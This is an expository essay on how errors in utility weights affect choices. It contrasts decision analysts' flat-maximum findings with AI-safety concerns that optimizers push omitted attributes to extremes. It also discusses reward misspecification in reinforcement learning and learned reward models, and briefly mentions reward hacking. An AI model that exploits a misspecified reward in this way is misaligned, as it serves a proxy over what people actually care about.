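# When errors in a utility function matter: flat maxima in decision analysis and extreme optima in large search spaces

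## Options, attributes, weights and the ways a utility function can be wrong

A utility function assigns every option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Decision analysts, who help people and organisations with hard choices, build these functions to compare airport sites, medical treatments or budgets. AI developers write them or fit them to data to set a system's goals. In both fields the function is usually somewhat wrong, and two lines of research seem to disagree about how much that matters.

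Decision analysts found that when someone picks from a few options by a weighted score, moderate errors in the weights usually do little harm. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) reviews several studies that support this, the oldest from 1938, and because of such results many authors advised giving every attribute the same weight. Writers on AI argue that when a powerful optimizer (a procedure that searches for the option with the highest score) maximizes a utility function that leaves out something people care about, it drives that thing to an extreme. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that a system whose objective covers only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

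The claims seem incompatible because omitting an attribute from a weighted score is the same as giving it a weight of zero, which is just another wrong weight. If wrong weights do little harm, it is hard to see why this one should be disastrous.

### A choice among three flats

Suppose a tenant has to choose among three flats and cares about rent, commute and noise. Choosing a flat is a common example in the field, and the UK Government's *Use of MCDA in options appraisal of economic cases* uses it to explain the method to civil servants. The numbers below are invented.

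| Flat | Rent per month | Commute | Noise at night | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £860 | 25 min | 66 dB | 80, 70, 10 |
| B | £1,100 | 35 min | 34 dB | 50, 50, 90 |
| C | £1,180 | 15 min | 46 dB | 40, 90, 60 |

Each flat is an option. Rent, commute and noise are attributes, the respects in which options differ and about which someone cares. To put pounds, minutes and decibels on a common footing, the tenant converts each into a score from 0, the worst level she would consider, to 100, the best she could hope for. Rent runs from £1,500 down to £700, the commute from 60 minutes down to 10, and noise from 70 decibels down to 30. The weighted additive model then multiplies each score by a weight, which says how much that attribute counts, and adds up the results:

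U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the option's score on the first attribute, w₁ is that attribute's weight, and n is the number of attributes. If the tenant's weights are 0.4 for rent, 0.3 for commute and 0.3 for noise, flat B gets 0.4 × 50 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.3 × 90 = 62. Flat C gets 61 and flat A gets 56, so she should take B.

The three flats make up her feasible set, the options she can have. A silent flat next to her office for £700 would score 100 on every attribute, but it isn't in the set because nobody is offering one. In larger problems, a formula often defines the feasible set instead of a list. Neth, following a model by the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, counts a state of the world as feasible if its cost stays within a budget and no attribute is below its floor, the lowest level it can reach. An attribute's floor may differ from the bottom of a person's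 scale. For example, a room above a nightclub at 90 decibels would score minus 50 on the tenant's noise scale.

All three flats lie on the trade-off frontier, which economists call the Pareto frontier after Vilfredo Pareto. A is the cheapest, B the quietest and C the closest to work, so switching from one to another always makes at least one attribute worse. A fourth flat at £1,200, 40 minutes away and with 50 decibels at night would lie off the frontier, because B is cheaper, quieter and closer to work. No set of positive weights would rank the fourth flat first.

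Adding up scores makes sense only if preferences meet certain conditions, which Keeney (1975) sets out in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*. Roughly, the rate at which the tenant would trade rent against commute must not depend on how noisy the flat is, and her attitude to gambles on one attribute must not depend on the levels of the others. Even then, the right formula may involve multiplication as well as addition. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, gives a case where addition fails. Health economists multiply the length of a life by its quality, because extra life of zero length is worth nothing, however good the health. Keeney still considers the simple forms the practical choice for four or more attributes, and often a good approximation when the conditions hold only loosely.

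### Three errors

The tenant's true utility is the score that reflects everything she cares about. It need not be possible for anyone to write it down, and Neth allows it to be arbitrarily complicated. The proxy utility is the score that she, or an agent acting for her, actually maximizes. The loss is the true utility of the best option minus the true utility of the option chosen.

A proxy can have the wrong weights. Suppose a letting agent working for the tenant gives commute a weight of 0.4 and noise 0.2, when the tenant's true weight for each is 0.3. Flat C then gets the agent's highest score. Its true utility is 61, against 62 for flat B, so choosing it leaves the tenant one point worse off.

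A proxy can also omit an attribute. An agent who never asks about noise scores the flats on rent and commute alone and picks A, the cheap flat above a bar. The loss is six points, and the tenant gets a flat with a noise score of 10.

The proxy may also include the right attribute but measure it badly. Suppose the agent knows the correct weights but takes the noise readings at midday, when the bar is shut and flat A registers only 38 decibels. Flat A's noise score rises from 10 to 80, and A ranks first again.

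| Score that is maximized | A | B | C | Choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utility | 56 | 62 | 61 | B | 0 |
| Wrong weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 62 | 58 | 64 | C | 1 |
| Noise omitted (0.4, 0.3, 0) | 53 | 35 | 43 | A | 6 |
| Noise measured at midday | 77 | 62 | 61 | A | 6 |

The weights in the third row add up to 0.7 rather than 1, but dividing them all by 0.7 would not change the order of the flats. Omitting noise is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. If the weights on rent and commute stay at 0.4 and 0.3, flat A wins until the weight on noise reaches 0.2, flat C wins from there to about 0.27, and flat B wins above that. In this small market, a weight of zero does no more damage than a weight of 0.1, because flat A wins either way.

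A wrong weight and a missing attribute differ more in practice than they do in the arithmetic. An analyst who doubts a weight can vary it and see whether the choice changes, but can't run that check on an attribute that nobody has listed.

Others classify these errors similarly but use different names. Neth distinguishes a "subset proxy", which omits some of what matters, from a proxy with a simpler formula, such as an unweighted sum, and from a proxy based on something merely correlated with what matters. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) distinguish misweighting, ontological errors, which use a different quantity to stand for the same concept (average traffic speed instead of commute time), and errors of scope, which measure the right quantity over too small a range of places or times. The midday noise reading is an error of scope. Their categories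 do not match the three errors here one for one. For example, they classify the omission of political cost from a simulated epidemic policy's score as an ontological error, but here it counts as an omitted attribute.

### Loss and disagreement between rankings

When a proxy is used to choose one option, it should be judged by how much true utility is lost by taking the option it ranks first, not by how closely its whole ranking agrees with the true one. The true ranking of the flats is B, C, A. The wrong weights give C, A, B, and the midday readings give A, B, C. Each gets two of the three pairwise comparisons backwards, but the tenant loses only one point by choosing C and six by choosing A. She will live in only one flat, so mistakes about the order of the others do her no harm.

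McClelland objected that earlier studies had mostly measured how well the scores from one set of weights correlate with the scores from another. That correlation is useful for predicting a grade or a diagnosis for every case, but a decision maker wants the best option, or at most a few good ones. McClelland therefore measured the true utility of the chosen option as a proportion of the highest utility available. One of his examples, taken from work by J. R. Newman, is an Automobile Club of Southern California system that rated 24 cars on 11 attributes. By the club's own weights, the best car scored 68 and the car chosen using equal weights scored 59, a loss of 13%. Using weights based only on the rank order of the attributes led to the same choice as the club's weights.

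A utility function normally has no natural zero or unit. A loss expressed as a percentage of the maximum depends on where the zero is set, so it means little unless the reader knows that. If the tenant added 100 points to every flat, the loss from omitting noise would still be six points, but it would fall from about 10% of the maximum to under 4%.

### Where the weights come from

An analyst gets weights by asking questions. *An improvement to swing techniques for elicitation in MCDM methods* (Danielson and Ekenberg, 2019) describes procedures ranging from simple ones, such as rating the attributes directly or dividing 100 points among them, to more elaborate interviews. In swing methods, the analyst asks the tenant to imagine a flat that is at its worst on every attribute and to say which one she would most like to improve from its worst level to its best. If she picks rent, that improvement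 gets 100 points, and she rates the other improvements against it. If she gives commute and noise 75 points each, dividing by the total of 250 gives weights of 0.4 for rent and 0.3 for each of the other two.

A weight obtained in this way applies only to a particular range of values. If the rents ran only from £800 to £1,200, the improvement from worst to best would be half as large and should get about 50 points instead of 100, even though the tenant cares about money as much as before. People who answer "how important is rent?" in the abstract tend to overlook the range, which is one common source of wrong weights. Weights can also be wrong because the questions are hard. Danielson notes in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* that people often struggle to state exact trade-offs, particularly when there are many criteria or much uncertainty.

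AI systems get their criterion in one of two main ways. In the older one, a designer writes it by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The designer supplies a reward function that scores each step, and the total over a whole run serves as the utility. The options are policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation.

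Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars trained in this way. For eight of these, the researchers explained how they had arrived at their reward functions, and all had worked in much the same way. They wrote down a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or the list of attributes until the car drove acceptably. This is the same kind of additive model as the tenant's, but built without an interview. Of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could test on this, seven gave a higher score to a drive that ends in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. Knox and colleagues also warn about missing attributes. If a score rewards progress towards the destination but has no term for passengers' comfort, discomfort doesn't lower the score, and the car may learn to accelerate and brake harshly.

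The other way starts from human judgements. Developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then fit a model, called a reward model, that assigns higher numbers to the preferred answers, and train the AI system to produce answers that get high numbers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also lists programs that check an answer automatically and labels produced by other AI systems as sources of feedback.

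Because a reward model is learned from a finite number of judgements, it can reward features that only happened to accompany good answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable an answer is, s is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on q. This error is the reverse of omitting an attribute, since s has a true weight of zero but receives a positive one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a related mistake, in which a proxy reward, whether hand-written or learned, gives credit for being in a good position to reach a goal as though that were part of the goal.

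A reward model is usually a neural network with a very large number of internal parameters, so a designer can't look for missing attributes by reading through a short list. Engineers also call these parameters "weights", though no single one represents how much safety or comfort counts, and they use "loss" for the error that training reduces. The shared vocabulary makes it easy to confuse two kinds of flatness. In the study of neural networks, a flat minimum is a setting of the parameters around which small changes hardly raise the training error. In decision analysis, a flat maximum is a best choice around which moderate errors in the utility weights reduce true utility only slightly. Training can bring a reward model to a flat minimum even if the human judgements behind it never covered something people care about, so a flat minimum is no evidence of a flat maximum.

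## Flat maxima: why wrong weights often cost little

Psychologists first came across the flat maximum when scoring mental tests. A test usually has several parts, and someone has to decide how much each counts towards the total. In 1938 the statistician Samuel Wilks proved that almost any positive weights give much the same totals when a test has many parts and people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* (John and Edwards, 1978) reports that test designers had almost stopped weighting the parts differently, and that researchers in other fields kept rediscovering the result.

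A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relation. Suppose the parts of a test all correlate 0.3 with one another, and half of them deserve three times as much weight as the rest. An examiner who weights them all equally gets totals that correlate 0.94 with the correct ones if the test has two parts, and 0.99 if it has twenty. Every total combines what the parts have in common, which reweighting can't alter, with what is particular to each, which cancels out more as the number of parts grows.

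### Predicting who does well in graduate school

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, tested the idea on predictions that experts make in their work. In 1954 Paul Meehl had reviewed roughly 20 studies that compared experts with statistical formulas, and in every study the formulas were at least as accurate as the experts. The weights in such formulas usually come from regression, which finds the weights that would have best predicted past cases. Dawes studied what happens when a formula uses other weights.

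Dawes's main example concerns 111 students whom Oregon's psychology department admitted between 1964 and 1967. In 1969 the faculty rated them from 5, for outstanding, down to 1, for those who had dropped out in academic difficulty. Dawes put each student's score on the Graduate Record Examination (a standard admissions test), undergraduate grades, and the selectivity of their undergraduate college on a common scale, then used them to predict the ratings.

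Dawes reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the equally weighted sum correlated 0.48 with the later faculty ratings. Regression weights fitted to half the students gave a correlation of only 0.38 when he cross-validated them by testing them on students not used in the fitting. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's, but this figure is based on only 23 students because the committee's rating scale had changed slightly from year to year.

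Equal weights can beat regression weights when the regression weights are estimated from too few cases. Dawes put the requirement at 15 or 20 cases per predictor, and half of the Oregon sample provides about 18, so luck may explain some of the gap. A better test of flatness is to compare equal weights with the weights that best fit all 111 students. Predictions from those best-fitting weights correlated 0.54 with the ratings, the highest correlation that any weighting of the same three facts could achieve for those students, and equal weights came fairly close.

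In a 1974 paper, Dawes and Corrigan presented the Oregon study alongside four other comparisons. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in each.

| Prediction | Experts | Formula imitating the experts | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, cross-validated | Best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from 11 personality scores | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
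| Illinois students' grades, from 10 facts (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| The same grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Oregon faculty ratings, from 3 facts | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses, from 3 features | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

The third column comes from a method psychologists called bootstrapping. Researchers fitted a weighted sum to an expert's judgements, then used the sum in place of the expert. The sum usually predicted better than the expert did. Dawes at first thought that the formula kept the expert's sound principles and removed the effects of headaches, boredom and tiredness.

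The random weights tested that explanation. For each predictor, a research assistant's program drew a number from a bell curve centred on zero, dropped any minus sign and used the result as the weight. Dawes had already arranged the predictors so that a higher number always predicted a higher outcome. The program did this 10,000 times for each example. On average, the random weights predicted about as well as the formulas that imitated experts, and drawing the weights from a uniform distribution made little difference. In a 1972 talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes concluded that his earlier explanation had been wrong. The experts' weights probably worked because they were close enough to the best ones, as were most other weights with the right signs.

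Equal weights must do better than the average random set, because an equally weighted score is the average of all the randomly weighted ones, and averaging partly cancels their separate errors. Adding predictors together has the same effect. If three predictors each correlate 0.3 with an outcome and 0.2 with one another, their sum correlates 0.9/√(3 + 6 × 0.2) = 0.44 with the outcome. Some of the 10,000 random sets must have done much worse than the average, but the average doesn't show how much worse.

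Equal weights also weren't always close to the best ones. In the first row, they account for about 12% of the variation in diagnoses (the square of 0.34), while the best weights account for 21%. Equal weights therefore lost nearly half of the variation that the personality scores could predict, even though each score was weighted in the right direction. Estimation problems can't explain this gap, since the sample had 861 patients and the regression weights kept their advantage under cross-validation.

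In the ellipse experiment, the experimenters gave each ellipse a value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. A plain sum of the three features still correlated 0.97 with that value. A weighted sum can therefore approximate quite a different formula well, provided that increasing each feature always moves the value in the same direction.

### How closely two weighted scores agree

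For two attributes, McClelland gives an exact formula for the correlation r between the true score and the equally weighted one. Let w be the true weight on the first attribute, 1 − w the true weight on the second, and p the correlation between the attributes across the options. Both attributes are on scales with the same spread. Then

r = √{[(1 + p)/2] / [1 − 2(1 − p)w(1 − w)]}

With that common spread set to 1, the numerator is the variance of the equally weighted score, and the denominator is the variance of the true score. The two are equal when w is 0.5, so r is 1. If the attributes are uncorrelated and one's true weight is three times the other's, r is √(0.5/0.625), or 0.89. At five to one it is 0.83, and even when one true weight is zero, r falls only to 0.71.

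A positive correlation between the attributes raises these figures, and a negative correlation lowers them. Three-to-one weights give 0.96 when p is 0.5 and 0.76 when p is −0.5, and the figure keeps falling as p approaches −1. McClelland objects to routine equal weighting, arguing that serious choices usually involve negatively correlated attributes.

In 1975, Einhorn and Hogarth worked out how low the correlation between an equally weighted score and the true score can be. If every pair of k attributes has correlation p and no true weight is negative, the two scores correlate at least √{[1 + (k − 1)p]/k}. For ten attributes with p = 0.5, that is at least 0.74, even if only one of the ten matters. As McClelland recounts, they concluded that for most prediction problems it isn't worth estimating the weights.

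In 1976, Wainer supposed that the best weights for two predictors were equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. He calculated that using equal weights instead would reduce the share of the outcome's variation explained by at most 2.1 percentage points on average. For uncorrelated predictors, the loss is half the square of the difference between the two best weights. If these are 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is 2 percentage points. Doubling the difference, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, quadruples the loss to 8 points.

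### From prediction to choice

In 1978 Remus and Jenicke objected, as McClelland did, to judging weights by correlations. They complained that Dawes and Corrigan had not considered the consequences of mistakes, such as turning away a good student. Dawes replied that a department with a fixed number of places just needs the best applicants in the pool, and that a correlation reflects rankings well. That answer is reasonable for a department with many places to fill, but weaker for somebody choosing a single flat.

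Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, measured the cost of a wrong choice directly and called the result a flat maximum. They were studying experiments in which psychologists pay volunteers to respond accurately. In one task, a volunteer has to say which of two objects is brighter. Suppose she earns one cent for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. She should name the first object whenever she thinks the chance that it is brighter exceeds 50%. If instead she requires a probability of t, and all degrees of confidence are equally common, their formula for her average pay in cents reduces to

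0.75 − (t − 0.5)²

A threshold of 0.4 costs her a hundredth of a cent, a little over 1% of her pay, and a threshold of 0.25 costs her about 8%. Researchers had hoped that volunteers would learn from their payments precisely how to respond, but a volunteer with quite a poor threshold earned nearly as much as one with the best. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards remarked that researchers had rediscovered flat maxima "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times", and they returned to the subject in their 1986 book *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research*.

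However, these percentages make the volunteer's loss look small, because they count money she could earn without looking. She would earn half a cent per trial if she named the first object every time. Paying attention adds only another quarter of a cent, and with a threshold of 0.25 she loses a quarter of that. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards recognised the problem and suggested measuring losses against the difference in earnings between careful and careless responding.

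Wrong weights can produce the same pattern. Suppose two attributes each run from 0 to 1, and the trade-off frontier is a quarter circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1. Draw the true weights as an arrow from the origin, with w₁ as its horizontal part and w₂ as its vertical part. The best option lies where this arrow, extended if necessary, meets the arc. Someone who uses other weights will choose the point where a different arrow meets the arc. Every point on the arc is one unit from the origin, so its true utility is the length of the true arrow multiplied by the cosine of the angle between that arrow and the point. At the best option the angle is zero and the cosine is 1. The share of the best utility that the chooser keeps is therefore

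share kept = cos θ

where θ is the angle between the true and the used weights. The next table gives some results when each attribute has a true weight of 0.5.

| Weights in the proxy | Angle of error | Option chosen (x₁, x₂) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54, 0.46 | 5° | 0.77, 0.64 | 0.4% |
| 0.59, 0.41 | 10° | 0.82, 0.57 | 1.5% |
| 0.68, 0.32 | 20° | 0.91, 0.42 | 6% |
| 0.79, 0.21 | 30° | 0.97, 0.26 | 13% |
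| 1, 0 | 45° | 1, 0 | 29% |

Moderate errors reduce utility only a little here, but large ones reduce it a lot. In the last row, the chooser gives the second attribute no weight and gets none of it. The rule also applies to the reverse mistake of using equal weights when the true weights are three to one. The arrows are then about 27 degrees apart, and the chooser gets 0.89 of the best possible utility. This matches the correlation of 0.89 for uncorrelated attributes because, when attributes are uncorrelated, the correlation between two weighted scores is also the cosine of the angle between their weights. With three or more attributes, the rule still holds if the frontier is the corresponding part of a sphere.

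### Why small errors have very small costs

The loss behaves in a similar way on many other frontiers. Imagine walking along a smooth frontier and recording the true utility at each point. At the best point utility has stopped rising and not yet begun to fall, so its slope is zero. A short distance d away, the loss is approximately

loss ≈ ½kd²

where k measures how sharply utility curves at the top. Wrong weights move the choice along the frontier by a distance roughly proportional to the error in the weights. The loss is therefore proportional to the square of that error, and half the error means a quarter of the loss. On the quarter circle the loss is 1 − cos θ, which is close to θ²/2 when the angle is small and in radians. Ten degrees is about 0.175 radians, giving the 1.5% in the table.

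Prediction has a version of this too, which Dawes used in his talk. Suppose a predictor correlates 0.71 with an outcome, but someone believes the correlation is 0.41. If the true correlation is r and the mistake is c, the average squared error of their predictions is 1 − r² + c². The mistake of 0.3 raises the error from 0.50 to about 0.59, an increase of less than a fifth, because the formula squares the mistake and so adds only 0.09.

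We can also see the result without calculus. The letting agent with the wrong weights on commute and noise chose flat C over flat B because C scored at least as well with his weights. Any true advantage of B over C must therefore come from the difference between his weights and the tenant's. Each weight was wrong by 0.1, and the flats differ by 40 points on commute and 30 on noise, so the loss could be at most 0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 30 = 7 points. The actual loss was one point. In general, the loss is at most the sum, over all attributes, of the error in the attribute's weight times the difference between the two options on that attribute.

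On a smooth frontier, a small error in the weights leads only to a nearby option. The loss depends on the error multiplied by the difference between the options, and because both are small, the loss is very small. The tenant's three flats are far apart, so the difference between them doesn't shrink with the error. But most small errors don't change which flat the tenant chooses, so they cause no loss. When a small error does change the choice, the two flats must have been nearly tied, so the loss is still small.

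Von Winterfeldt and Edwards thought that their argument for flat maxima meant little for short lists of options, and that it applied fully when the options form a continuum and none is worse than another in every circumstance. Having more options therefore does not by itself turn a small loss from wrong weights into a large one.

The squared-error argument requires a smooth frontier with its best point in the interior. If the best option is at the end of the range, utility may still be rising there, and moving away from it loses utility in proportion to the distance. At a sharp corner, a small error in the weights may have no effect, while a slightly larger one moves the choice along the next stretch of frontier. The loss from a given error is also larger when the frontier is less curved, which the name "flat maximum" can obscure. The distance d that the error moves the choice is roughly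 proportional to 1/k, so by the formula above the loss is too. On a nearly straight frontier, k is small, so even a slight error in the weights can move the choice a long way and cause a large loss.

### Choosing the attributes and their direction

Dawes attributed the success of simple weighted sums to people being good at picking out the relevant variables and knowing whether higher or lower values are better, but bad at combining many pieces of information in their heads, which the formula does for them. A 1972 study by Einhorn illustrates both points. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a number of features and then rated overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did predict survival.

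Each weight must have the right sign, because a wrong sign can do far more damage than a wrong size. If two uncorrelated attributes deserve equal weight and someone reverses the sign of one weight, the correlation between the resulting score and the true one falls from 1 to 0. Dawes also required that a higher value on each variable predict a better outcome whatever the values of the others. Some variables, such as room temperature, fail this test because too much is as bad as too little. An analyst can usually fix that by scoring the distance from the ideal value.

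One well-chosen variable can sometimes predict as well as several, so leaving variables out does not always make predictions worse. In 1976, Libby asked 43 loan officers to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios that the officers had requested. They classified 44.4 firms correctly on average. Dawes pointed out that the ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 48 correctly. Dawes and Corrigan held that the whole trick was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

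Flatness also makes it hard to find out someone's weights. Dawes concluded that weighted sums are poor models of how people think, because so many different weights fit the same judgements. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) disputes the common view that this insensitivity is a curse, arguing that it lets an organisation choose whichever scoring system is cheapest and easiest to use. That seems right as long as the options stay much the same. But if many sets of weights fit past choices equally well, those choices give little guidance about which set to trust when the frontier has a different shape.

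All of these comparisons take the list of attributes as given. In the Oregon study, the three facts accounted for only about 29% of the variation in faculty ratings, even with the best possible weights. The rest came from things outside the list, from chance and from disagreement among the raters. Equal weights look good because they predict nearly as well as the best weights for the same three facts, but the comparison leaves out any fact that nobody recorded. Dawes thought that finding the right variables was a more important problem than weighting them.

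The tenant's letting agent would not pick flat B under any positive weighting of rent and commute, because flat A is both cheaper and closer to work.

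## When wrong weights do matter: choices among the best trade-offs

McClelland accepted the mathematics behind equal weights but denied that it applies to most decisions. Nearly all of that mathematics comes from prediction, where a formula has to score every case. A decision maker picks only one option, and with positive weights that option is always on the trade-off frontier. The weights therefore affect only which of the frontier options the decision maker picks.

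### Correlations on the frontier

One of McClelland's examples is admission to graduate school. A committee doesn't need a formula to choose an applicant with a test score of 700 and a grade average of 3.8 over one with 400 and 2.5. The choice is harder when one applicant has the better test score and another has the better grades. Test scores and grades tend to rise together across all applicants, and equal weights predict well when they do. But among the applicants on the frontier, a better test score always comes with worse grades, so the two correlate negatively. An equally weighted score can then agree very poorly with the true one, according to McClelland's formula.

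He estimated that in realistic problems with two attributes, the correlation between them on the frontier is between −0.7 and −1. For example, eight of the cars rated by the Automobile Club of Southern California were on the frontier for quality and price, and the correlation between quality and cheapness for those eight was −0.87.

Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, show how removing dominated options changes the correlations between attributes. An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. They gave eight imaginary cars random scores on four attributes, and every pair of attributes happened to correlate positively. Four of the cars were dominated, and removing them lowered the correlation between the second and third attributes from 0.06 to −0.89. For a buyer with true weights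 of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the best car is worth 78.7 points, but equal weights lead to one worth 65.1, a loss of 17.3%.

Equal weights put the same car first among all eight cars as among the undominated ones, because a dominated car can never rank first under positive weights. Removing the dominated cars therefore did not cause this loss. The positive correlations in the full list only made the choice look safer than it was.

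David Seaver had noticed the same pattern in 1973, in unpublished work that Stillwell and Edwards report. He took 1,000 options with five attributes each, 100 of them on the frontier, and compared scores from different sets of weights. The true weights were in the ratio 81:49:25:9:1.

| Weights used | Correlation with true scores, all 1,000 options | Correlation with true scores, the 100 on the frontier |
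|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Equal | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0.34 | −0.16 |

Weights in the right order did almost as well on the frontier as elsewhere, although they were much too close to equal. Equal weights did clearly worse there, and weights in the wrong order were worse than useless.

### How the shape of the frontier affects the loss

A low correlation between scores is still not a loss. To find the loss, McClelland used a family of frontiers for two attributes that each run from 0 to 1:

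x₁ᵃ + x₂ᵃ = 1

The exponent a describes how severe the trade-off is. When a is 1, the frontier is a straight line, and each gain on one attribute requires an equal loss on the other. When a is 2, the frontier is the quarter circle, and the share of utility kept is the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the weights used. When a is 8, the frontier nearly reaches the corner where both attributes are at their best. One option there scores 0.92 on both, so it is close to the best choice whatever the weights. McClelland considered 1 and 8 the limits of what analysts are likely to meet.

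He worked through an example on the quarter circle with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The best option is (0.95, 0.32), with a utility of 0.79. Equal weights lead to (0.71, 0.71), with a utility of 0.71, or about 90% of the best. Swapping the two weights by mistake leads to (0.32, 0.95), which gives only 60% of the best utility. The table uses his general formula to extend the example to a severe trade-off and a mild one. Its last column gives the worst result for equal weights, which occurs when one attribute deserves all the weight.

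| a | Best option | Kept with equal weights | Kept with reversed weights | Least that equal weights can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 71% | 33% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.95, 0.32 | 89% | 60% | 71% |
| 8 | 0.97, 0.83 | 98% | 92% | 92% |

The effect of shape is even clearer when the errors are smaller. If the true weights are 0.4 and 0.6, someone who chooses using equal weights keeps 99.7% of the best utility when a is 8, 98% when a is 2, and 88.7% when a is 1.1. The same error loses about 40 times as much utility on the nearly straight frontier (a = 1.1) as on the one that bulges most (a = 8).

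The reason is how far the choice moves. On these frontiers, the option with the highest weighted score satisfies

x₁/x₂ = (w₁/w₂)^(1/(a − 1))

On the quarter circle the exponent is 1, so the chosen option's two attributes are in the same proportion as the weights. When a is 8, the exponent is one seventh, and a three-to-one ratio of weights leads to an option only 1.17 times as high on one attribute as on the other. When a is 1.1, the exponent is 10, and changing the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.6 moves the choice from (0.53, 0.53) to (0.02, 0.99), almost to one end of the curve.

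On a straight frontier, a tiny change in the weights can move the choice from one end to the other. Every option scores 0.5 when the weights are equal, but one end is best when they differ at all. Suppose the true weights are 0.4 and 0.6 but the chooser uses 0.51 and 0.49. She picks the wrong end and gets 0.4 instead of 0.6, a loss of a third. On the quarter circle, she would lose about 2% from the same mistake. If a is less than 1, the frontier curves inwards, and a weighted sum always selects one of the ends, where one attribute is at its best and the other at its worst.

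So even the correct weights can select an extreme option. When a is 1.1 and the true weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the best option has almost none of the first attribute, and moving to the middle would lower utility. An attribute close to zero therefore doesn't prove that the utility function is bad. But this conclusion depends on the additive model, in which gaining a point near the bottom of a scale is worth the same as gaining one near the top.

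McClelland's percentages also make the wrong weights look somewhat better than they are, because he measured from an option that is worst on both attributes. That option is far below the frontier, and nobody would choose it. In the quarter-circle example, the worst option on the frontier has a true utility of 0.25. Equal weights achieve 85% of the possible improvement over that option, and reversed weights achieve 41%.

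With more than two attributes, the negative correlations are weaker, because people can gain on one attribute by giving up a little on several others. If all pairs among k attributes correlate equally, the correlation can't be lower than −1/(k − 1), which is −0.14 for eight attributes. McClelland found that the average correlation on his frontiers was close to that limit whatever the value of a. He found the same in a real case, a Massachusetts school board dividing a fixed budget among language arts, mathematics, science and social studies. Across the six budgets the board considered, the correlations between subjects ranged from −0.96 to 0.73 and averaged −0.33, the limit for four attributes.

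Losses can grow even as correlations weaken. Suppose one attribute deserves a weight of 0.7 and the others share the remaining 0.3 equally. If the frontier is the corresponding part of a sphere, a chooser who uses equal weights keeps 93% of the best utility with two attributes, 69% with four and 45% with ten. The share falls because equal weighting gives the most important attribute less weight as the number of attributes increases.

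### Police ammunition in Denver

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which they expected to more reliably stop an armed person from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that the new bullets would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what they wanted a bullet to do, then had ballistics experts rate 80 kinds of ammunition on those criteria.

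Dawes told the story in 1979 as a success for equal weights. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones. These weights led to a bullet that was both better at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause injury than the one in use. The City Council and the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it.

McClelland used the same ratings as a warning. He considered two attributes, stopping effectiveness and the avoidance of severe injury, each scaled from 0 to 1. Only three of the 80 bullets could rank first under any weighted sum of the two.

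| Stopping effectiveness | Avoidance of injury | Best when the weight on stopping effectiveness is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | below 0.33 |
| 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.33 to 0.54 |
| 1 | 0 | above 0.54 |

By Dawes's count, eight bullets were on the trade-off frontier, including the three winners. The other five were in dents in the frontier, below the straight line between two of the winners. For any weights, at least one winner scored higher than they did, so an option can be on the frontier without any weighted sum choosing it.

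Equal weights select the middle bullet. If the true weight on stopping effectiveness were 0.7, the best bullet would have a utility of 0.7 and the middle one 0.7 × 0.28 + 0.3 × 0.86 = 0.45, which is 65% of the best. If only stopping effectiveness mattered, the middle bullet would have just 28% of the best bullet's utility. But if the true weight on stopping effectiveness is below 0.6, the middle bullet has at least 85% of the best utility.

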